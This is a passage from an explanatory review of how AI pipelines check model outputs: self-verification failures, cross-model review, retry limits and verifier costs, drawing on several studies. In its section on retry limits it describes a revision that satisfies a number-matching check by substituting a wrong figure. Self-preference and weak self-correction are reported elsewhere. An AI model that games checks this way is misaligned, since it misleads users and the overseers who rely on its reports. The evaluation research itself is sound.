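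The second possible cause was that the verifiers pay too little attention to the image. The researchers replaced each image with the most similar other image from the same collection and task type. The verifiers still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers and 70.4% of the right answers that they had accepted before. Because the swap removed right and wrong acceptances at nearly the same rate, the verifiers seem to have used the image to some extent, but not in a way that separated right answers from wrong ones.

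These rates are probably higher than in many other settings. The paper also reports that five models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical image benchmarks than on general ones.

### Turning an answer into a test it could fail

The paper's repair, called MirageCheck, replaces the broad question "Is this answer correct?" with a narrow question about something visible. It uses the same model throughout and applies only to answers that an ordinary self-check has accepted:

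1. **Contrast.** In a fresh context, the model answers the question again without seeing its first answer. The system turns the difference between the two answers into a neutral question about the image.
2. **Measure.** Another fresh call receives only the image and this neutral question. It records what it sees without knowing either answer.
3. **Bind.** The model receives the recorded observation and both answers in random order, and decides which answer the observation supports. The system keeps its acceptance only if the observation supports the original answer.

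Suppose the first answer places a shadow in the left lung and the second places it in the right. The neutral question might be which side of the spine the shadow is on. The second answer only identifies what to look for and doesn't count as a vote against the first.

The researchers compared this with an ordinary self-check, with answering again and comparing, and with SGV, an existing method that makes the model describe the relevant parts of the image before it sees the answer. The averages below cover all six models and five datasets. The false rejection rates follow from the published figures for balanced accuracy and false acceptance:

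| Method | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-check | 73% | 16% | 55.5% |
| Answer again, then compare | 90% | 5% | 52.6% |
| SGV | 59% | 26% | 57.8% |
| MirageCheck | 40% | 38% | 61.2% |

(The paper's figures do not all agree. The comparison implies 72.9% for the ordinary self-check rather than 71.0%, and the text puts MirageCheck's improvement on SGV at 14.6 points, whereas these averages give 19.4.)

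Answering again was the worst method, accepting nine in ten wrong answers. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) reports a related problem in a small coding test, where a judge that solved each task first could carry its own mistakes into its verdicts.

MirageCheck accepted far fewer wrong answers but also rejected 38% of the correct ones. Part of its improvement therefore comes from being stricter, although its higher balanced accuracy shows that it also distinguished right answers from wrong ones somewhat better. The models' first answers were right 41% of the time on average. At that accuracy, the rates in the table give a verifier gain of about 3 points for the ordinary self-check and 11 for MirageCheck. MirageCheck's balanced accuracy was still poor at 61.2%, and on one of the five datasets it was slightly lower than the ordinary self-check's.

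The same design could work on text, though the researchers tested it only on images. It resembles the earlier rule for tables, in which a program looks up City B's emissions for 2024 and compares the result with the note. When the source is ordinary prose, a model call that hasn't seen the note could do the lookup.

### Errors that a model corrects only in someone else's text

A model can also fail to correct an error in its own work that it would recognise elsewhere. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. In one example, the model corrected the statement "1 + 1 is 3" in a user's message, but when its own answer contained the statement, it finished the answer without correcting it.

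Tsui calls this difference the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's text) / (accuracy when the error is in the user's text).

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when an error is in its own text instead of the user's. A model that reached the right answer 80% of the time when the user had made the error, but 20% when the error was in its own text, would have a blind spot of 75%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in long reasoning, on tests that ranged from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics problems.

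Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, which would bring a blind spot of 64.5% down to about 7%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models evidently had the knowledge to correct many of these errors but needed a cue to use it.

Tsui traces the problem to training data. In the ordinary fine-tuning collections the study examined, the typical example contained no words that signal a correction. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 and 170 such words. Further training on only 5,306 examples of corrected errors cut the blind spot by 76.0%. These results fit the finding that reasoning models already check themselves as they write, and suggest that the 64.5% average may overstate the problem for them.

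The effect of "Wait" also depends on the kind of error. Tsui planted most of the errors and could therefore use exactly the same mistake in both positions. A separate test used errors the models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented these as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may not have known enough to catch the rest, in which case no change of wording would help.

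The blind spot matters most when a model continues from its own mistake within one answer. A verifier that receives the text in a new call should avoid this problem, because the text is then input, much like a user's message. But it will still lack any knowledge that the writer lacked. The medical verifiers worked in fresh contexts but accepted most of their wrong answers.

### Preferring its own output

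Some pipelines ask a model to choose between two drafts, or between its own draft and another writer's correction, rather than judge one answer at a time. A model with self-preference ranks its own version higher than the quality justifies.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a November report from the research group Epoch AI, reports that six models attempted tasks from Epoch's own work and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. The tasks include graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*), so the models were judging whole pieces of work, which is harder than judging whether a source supports one claim.

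Better models may not solve this problem. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes increased it.

A pipeline can reduce this risk by not asking a model to rank its own work. If a reviewer proposes a different figure for City B, a program can check it against the source table. When a choice needs judgement, such as which of two summaries is clearer, a model that wrote neither is the safer judge.

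### Reviews in a fresh context and by a second model

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) directly compares a fresh context with a different model. For the test, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short works in Korean, ten each of pieces of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. It then inserted 150 errors, five per work, including false facts, contradictions and missing features.

Claude reviewed the works either in the conversation that had produced them or in a fresh context. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed them too. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors and calculated an F1 score, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of findings that matched one. The reviewers in this table all had the same instructions and saw only the work itself:

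| Reviewer | All works | Code | Tutorials | Scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, fresh context | 28.6% | 40.7% | 24.5% | 20.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1% | 29.8% | 40.7% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.0% | 23.4% | 38.1% | 25.6% |

The fresh context made little difference. Claude scored 27.1% when it reviewed a work in the original conversation, and the 1.5-point gap between this and its fresh-context score was not statistically significant. When Claude was asked in that same conversation to check again for anything it had missed, the score fell to 21.7%, significantly worse than one review in a fresh context.

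Song's reviewers were explicitly told to look for errors, which may have much the same effect as "Wait". This could explain the apparent contradiction with Tsui's result, in which the position of an error mattered a great deal.

GPT-5.4's overall score was not significantly higher than Claude's in a fresh context either, but the two models found partly different errors. In the main comparison, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that Claude also found. Together they found 85 (56.7%), while two fresh reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%).

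The second model may have helped because it was the better reviewer, not because it was different. GPT-5.4 found 64 errors by itself, as many as two reviews by Claude. On the 29 works for which Song could make the comparison, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that was not significant. The experiment therefore supports adding a capable second model, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the models being different.

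The two models tended to miss the same planted errors. Together they found 56.7% of them. If their misses had been independent, they would have found about 64%, given their individual rates. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total only to 58.0%.

A weak second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reviewed Claude's work no better than Claude did. It scored 27.0% with the same instructions and 24.0% when it also saw the original request.

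A different model also raises false alarms. Song's automatic sorting attributed 9.4% of the other models' incorrect findings to gaps or differences in the reviewer's knowledge. In most of these cases, the reviewer had flagged a real feature or tool as nonexistent. A pipeline that reports on recent events could have the same problem if its verifier relies on memory.

The measurements are rough. Nobody checked the matching program's results by hand, and it could credit a reviewer for naming the right line without identifying the error. In the main comparison, 20 of Claude's 30 fresh reviews were in English, which may have lowered their scores because the program searched for Korean keywords. Claude's results also varied widely, from 56 errors in one run to 37 and 29 in two others. Still, every mixed pair of runs found more errors than any pair of Claude reviews.

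Song also applied the two-review comparison to existing data on 900 responses from older models, and found no detectable advantage for the mixed pair.

### Choosing between a fresh context, a different model and new evidence

Giving the verifier a fresh context is easy and separates it from the writer's reasoning, so it makes sense as the default. But the evidence from images and planted errors suggests that a fresh context does little by itself to expose a misreading, so it is a weak reason to trust the verdict.

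The evidence is stronger for using a different model as the checker. Lu and colleagues found larger gains when the checker came from a different model family, and the medical verifiers were less likely to accept other models' errors than their own. However, the second model has to be good at the task, and its errors will still overlap with the first model's. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models, which found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

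New evidence can expose errors that neither of these remedies can catch. In the bus example, no verifier can tell from the note on City B alone that its figure is a target, but even a modest model might if it is given the source document. Supplying the document isn't enough, though, because agents in the failed runs described earlier often ignored contrary evidence in their input. The verifier should have to extract a specific fact from the source, and that fact should determine the verdict.

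For factual claims, this is a reason to start by giving the verifier the source and a narrow question, and only then to try a different model. That order is a judgement, because hardly any of these studies had models check factual claims against sources. Lu and colleagues' questions and Kumaran and colleagues' trivia came without documents, and Tsui mainly used mathematics. Zhou and colleagues included some questions about short passages, but no retrieved sources. The medical images are a kind of source, but reading a scan is very different from reading a report.

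Song did include a small fact-checking test, based on 12 news articles that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had already examined. Over three reviews each, GPT-5.4 found 76.7% of the 43 known errors and Claude in a fresh context found 55.8%. Together they found 86.0%, but that total combines six reviews. At most 15.5% of any reviewer's findings matched a known error. In the cardiology audit described earlier, the model that wrote the answers also judged some of the claims, but the audit did not compare it with an equally capable model from another family.

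A more direct experiment would take natural errors from a pipeline's task results and separately vary whether the verifier is the model that made them and whether it can open the source. That would show how much of a model's tendency to accept its own errors remains when it can read the right answer in the source.

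## What happens after a failed check, and how much the output improves

Flagging an error doesn't correct it. After a failed check, the pipeline still has to do something with the output, and a poor choice can leave the user worse off than no check at all. This table lists the usual responses, with examples from the bus question:

| Response | When it helps | Error it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the claim | The answer doesn't depend on it | Without City C's figures, City A seems to have the largest percentage cut |
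| Retry with feedback | The source has the right answer and the feedback identifies the mistake | The writer fixes one figure and changes a correct one |
| Search again | The evidence is missing | A new page supplies a figure for another year |
| Move to a stronger model | The first model misread a source it had | The stronger model repeats a mistake in the source, at a higher price |
| Withhold the output | A wrong answer would do serious harm | After a false rejection, the user loses a correct answer |
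| Send it to a person | The case needs judgement | The person approves the error, or answers too late |

Deleting a claim takes the least computation of these options, but it is risky for any answer that compares several results, even though it looks the safest. A pipeline that deletes a claim should therefore check the summary against the question again.

A retry works best when it starts before the mistake. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, tested this with eight models, which reasoned one step at a time through questions in mathematics, science and common sense. When told that its answer was wrong, a model picked the step it judged to be the first faulty one and resumed from the step before. It reached the right answer two to four times as often when the steps it kept had no errors as when they still contained one.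 Three stronger models, rather than people, decided where the first mistake was. In the bus pipeline, this result favours rerunning the step that misread the City B document over asking the last call to rewrite the summary.

### Why retries need a limit

A simple retry loop looks like this:

```
write a draft
for attempts 1 to 3:
    check the draft against the sources
    if it passes: deliver it and stop
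    if attempts remain: revise it, using the reason it failed
withhold the answer or send it to a person
```

Without the limit, the loop would run until some draft passed, which is dangerous when the sources don't contain the answer. If every draft were wrong, the loop would end only when the verifier missed an error. Suppose the verifier catches a share *d* of wrong drafts, independently each time. The chance that a wrong draft gets through within *n* attempts is then 1 − *d*ⁿ. If *d* is 90%, this is 10% for one attempt, 27% for three and 65% for ten.

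Retries are much safer when the pipeline is usually right. In the invented set of 100 claims from the first section, 4.7% of the claims the verifier accepted were wrong. If the pipeline replaced each rejected claim with independent attempts until one passed, it would deliver all 100 claims, and the expected share of wrong claims would still be only 4.7%.

Revisions based on feedback are not independent, though, and may satisfy the check without correcting the error. Suppose a check requires every number to appear in the source, and it rejects a draft that gives City B's 2024 emissions as 560 tonnes. If the writer replaces 560 with 540, which the source gives as the 2030 target, the draft passes with the wrong figure for 2024.

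One protection is to restrict what a repair may change. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks the claims in research papers, partly by running the papers' code. When a run fails, an agent may fix software versions, file paths and launch settings, but it may not change the model, the data or the evaluation. It also may not make a repair just because a result differs from the published one. Of 56 planned tests, 24 gave usable evidence without repairs. The first round of repairs added seven, the second four and the third one, so a limit of three rounds lost little usable evidence.

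### Finding an error and fixing it

In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured detection and repair separately. They studied ten agents that type commands to carry out computing tasks, such as making one program wait until a database is ready. They used language models to mark the earliest point in each run when the agent had a complete solution, and to record what its later checks found. They then replayed the commands up to that point and scored the solution with the benchmark's official tests.

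| Measure | Average over ten agents |
|---|---|
| First solutions that the agent went on to check | 99.5% |
| Wrong solutions in which the check found an error | 61.4% |
| Correct solutions that passed the check | 90.3% |
| Reported errors that were real | 92.7% |
| Passed solutions that were correct | 51.5% |
| Detected errors that the agent repaired | 49.4% |

Multiplying the detection and repair rates suggests that the agents noticed and fixed only about 30% of their wrong first solutions. A pass was weak evidence that a solution was correct, because the published averages imply that only about three in ten first solutions were right.

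Accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final one. The checks may not account for all of this gain, because an agent may not have treated its first complete solution as finished and might have kept improving it without the checks. All the agents also ran in the same software framework, which may have encouraged them to check.

Agents repaired between 24% and 76% of the errors they detected, and those that repaired a larger share also had much higher final accuracy (a correlation of 0.98). Part of this correlation is automatic, since each successful repair counts as a correct final answer.

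Training can improve this stage. Luo and colleagues had three Qwen models each produce a first solution, then had a stronger model take over to check and repair it. They trained the Qwen models only on the part the stronger model added. Success rates rose by 9.7 to 16.9 points, which was 4.5 to 8.6 points more than with training on the stronger model's complete runs. Training on corrections of a model's own kinds of mistakes seems to be more useful than training on a stronger model's work from start to finish.

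### When correction breaks right answers

Samanta and colleagues also tested correction without the evidence an agent at a terminal gets from running its solution. Each model judged its own answer and, if it found the answer wrong, looked for the first faulty step and tried again. The models flagged 68.3% of wrong answers, but also 33.1% of right ones. The procedure corrected 6.2% of the initially wrong answers and made 10.9% of the initially right ones wrong.

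The effect on overall accuracy depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If that share is *a*, accuracy changes by

(1 − *a*) × 6.2% − *a* × 10.9%.

Accuracy falls whenever the starting accuracy, *a*, is above about 36%. At these rates, a model that started at 70% would lose almost 6 percentage points.

Asking the model for nine judgements instead of one did not solve the problem and mostly changed how strict the verifier was. When the system attempted a correction only if all nine judgements were "wrong", it broke 6.0% of the right answers and fixed 3.5% of the wrong ones. When a majority was enough, it broke 12.7% and fixed 6.3%.

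The way the loop ended was a better guide to whether the correction had helped:

| How the loop ended | Right answers broken | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The model accepted an answer | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| The model rejected the answer but found no faulty step | 51.3% | 2.0% |
| The loop reached its limit | 77.4% | 5.4% |

Samanta and colleagues therefore made the system return to its first answer in the last two cases. With this rule, correction helped more than it harmed in nearly every round. They chose the rule after seeing these rates and apparently tested it on the same questions, so it may work less well on new ones.

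Going back to the first draft makes sense when the verifier is often wrong, but not when the check has found a definite error. If a program has established that City B's figure is for 2030, for example, going back would reintroduce the error, so the pipeline should withhold the figure instead.

### Running a system without its verifier

The most direct way to measure a verifier's benefit is to run the system without it. When Zhang and colleagues did this with their multimodal research system, only 68 of 100 tasks produced a report. Fourteen failed at the planning stage because of parsing errors, repetitive output or incorrect tool calls, and another 18 failed during research. Part of the verifier's value was therefore in catching malformed output rather than false claims.

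Without the verifier, citation accuracy was 30.3% in the 68 reports that were completed, compared with 87.5% for the full system. The tasks that failed without a verifier may have been the harder ones. If so, the comparison understates the verifier's benefit. But the full system also made 12.8 searches per task instead of 5.1, and some of the gain may come from the extra searching. Testing a version without a verifier that made as many searches would separate the two effects.

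*FactReview* allows a finer comparison because Yue and colleagues removed one check at a time. The experimental design check tests whether each conclusion has a matching experiment and whether the comparisons are fair. Removing it raised the share of flawed or questionable claims that the system labelled "supported" from 6.8% to 12.7%, and the share of sound claims with that label from 77.6% to 80.2%. The check therefore kept about 180 flawed or questionable claims from being labelled "supported", but also about 105 sound ones.

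How the system combined its evidence mattered almost as much. Normally a program applies fixed rules to the findings of each check. When a language model applied the same written rules to the same findings, the share of bad claims that passed rose to 12.4%. Keeping that decision in ordinary code is an easy way to let fewer bad claims through.

A second check can also be expensive for what it adds. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, which judges whether an agent's work meets a list of criteria. One model looks for evidence and makes claims about it. A separate model call, the faithfulness checker, then tests the claims that need interpretation. It sees only the claim and the cited passage. Sauron returns rejected claims with a reason, and if its budget runs out, it marks any undecided criterion as unmet.

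Removing the faithfulness checker, which gives a second opinion on the evidence, lowered Sauron's F1 score for finding unmet criteria by 0.03, from 0.96, and cut its cost by 34%. Hiding the log of the agent's actions, which serves as evidence, lowered the score by 0.15, five times as much. These scores measure the accuracy of the verdicts, so they don't show how much an agent's work would improve if it acted on those verdicts.

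*MemFlow* (Chen, Li and Wang, 2026) tested escalation in a system that answers questions about long conversations and documents with a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. If the answer lacks support in the retrieved text, the system searches more thoroughly and answers again with the same model. It did this for 14.9% of questions and kept the new answer for 3.4%. Removing the validator and the escalation lowered accuracy from 52.4% to 44.7%.

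The 7.7-point drop is poor evidence for the benefit of escalation. Replacing 3.4% of the answers can raise accuracy by at most 3.4 points, so more than half of the drop must have another cause. Removing any of several other components also lowered accuracy by 7.6 to 9.5 points, so the reduced versions may have shared some other difference from the full system.

### Withholding results in a retail test

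A verifier can make a system's output more reliable without improving any of its work. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) tested this in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* on simulated customer service for a shop, where agents handle orders, returns and refunds. After each run, the same model that had done the work read up to the last eight messages, each cut to 300 characters, and decided whether the task was complete. It couldn't look at the shop's database. A separate hidden test determined whether the result was correct.

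The verifier rejected 83 of 137 invalid runs and 16 of 92 correct ones. The system didn't count six of the other 54 invalid runs as accepted because the agent had not ended the task normally. That left 48 wrongly accepted runs out of 229, or 21.0%. Without the verifier's rejections, the system would have wrongly accepted 131 runs, or 57.2%.

The verifier did not make the agents better at the task, because it ran after the hidden test had scored their work and no agent got to try again. The number of correct runs stayed at 92, and the system now withheld 16 of them. The remaining results were more trustworthy. If every correct run that the verifier passed is counted as accepted, 76 of 124 accepted runs were correct (61%), compared with 92 of 223 (41%) without the check.

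A comparison with other ways of helping the agents shows the same difference between doing the work and filtering it. The percentages are shares of all runs, and "correct" includes correct runs that a verifier withheld:

| Version | Correct | Wrongly accepted | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No additions | 37.9% | 58.3% | 1.4 cents |
| Evaluation with repair | 36.2% | 57.0% | 2.7 cents |
| Prewritten plan for each task | 48.1% | 50.2% | 1.4 cents |
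| Final verifier | 40.2% | 21.0% | 1.6 cents |
| Plan, repair, verifier and other additions | 35.9% | 18.3% | 7.4 cents |

The plan improved the output, which the verifier then filtered. Evaluation with repair roughly doubled the cost without raising the success rate. The samples differ somewhat between rows, especially in the last one, which has only 142 runs, so small differences in the results mean little. For example, the version with a verifier had a 2.3-point higher share of correct runs, but the check can't have caused this because the hidden test had already scored the runs.

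Withholding output also protects less when an agent acts than when it writes. A pipeline can hold back a report before anyone reads it, but rejecting a finished customer-service run doesn't reverse a refund the agent has already paid. The pipeline has to check such actions before the agent takes them.

The same verifier may be too strict elsewhere. In a small test on airline bookings, it again rejected 61% of the invalid runs, but it also rejected 7 of the 17 correct ones.

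### What checking costs

Withholding results that fail a check is worthwhile when the harm it prevents exceeds the value of the correct results it withholds. In the retail test, the verifier prevented 83 wrong acceptances and withheld 16 correct results. Ignoring its small running cost, the check is therefore worth having unless the value of a correct result is more than about five times the harm of a wrong acceptance.

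Zhang, Xu and Chen made a similar calculation for tasks that change the shop's records, but did not deduct the value of correct results that were withheld. When they set the loss from a wrong acceptance at $2, the prewritten plan was worth $1.97 per run and the verifier $1.53. When they set it at $200, the plan was worth $35 and the verifier $97.

Checks that open sources or run code cost much more than checks that only read a few messages. Model calls in *FactReview* cost an average of $3.20 per paper, and papers with a completed experiment cost $14.40 each, mostly for computing time. Sauron cost about $3 per agent run, with an average of 26 criteria per run.

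Sauron avoids part of this expense by grouping criteria that need the same evidence. Giving each criterion its own investigation raised the cost by 63%. Grouping and parallel work also save time. Sauron checked ten runs one after another in 17 minutes, while Gandalf, a competing verifier, took 71 minutes. Retries are harder to speed up because each has to wait for the previous verdict.

MemFlow saves money by checking answers with a program first. The program catches empty answers and explicit refusals, and the model judges only the answers that remain. The validator and escalation together used about 17% of the system's input tokens. However, the program lets answers of six words or fewer skip the model's check. That would be a bad rule for the bus question, where the whole answer could be "City B" and the model wouldn't check it.

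### Where to spend human attention

People can review only some of a pipeline's output, and the runs the verifier rejected can be the wrong ones to choose. In the retail figures, the verifier was wrong more often when it accepted a run than when it rejected one. Of the 124 accepted runs in the calculation above, 48 were wrong (39%), while 16 of the 99 rejected runs were correct (16%).

Suppose a reviewer always judges correctly, a correct result is worth $5 and a wrong acceptance costs $200. Reviewing a rejected run then recovers an average of 81 cents, while reviewing an accepted run saves about $77. If a correct result is instead worth $20 and a wrong acceptance costs $2, reviewing the rejected run is worth more, at $3.23 compared with 77 cents. These figures exclude the chance that the reviewer also repairs a rejected run, which would make reviewing rejections more valuable.

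When errors would have serious consequences, reviewers should spend much of their time on accepted output. They can start with claims that would change the answer if wrong and claims on which two judges disagree. They also need to check a random sample of the rest, because only that sample gives a fair estimate of how many errors get through.

Good evidence can make each review faster. Yue and colleagues had ten graduate students with reviewing experience assess 36 papers. With a *FactReview* report, which links each verdict to a passage, a publication or a run of the code, the students found an average of 9.4 known problems per paper in 24.8 minutes. With a report from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, they found 7.1 in 33.7 minutes, and without help they found 5.6 in 95.6 minutes. These times exclude producing the reports, which could take up to an hour. The comparison may also favour *FactReview*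 somewhat, because the list of known problems began with claims that its software had extracted, although people corrected and extended the list.
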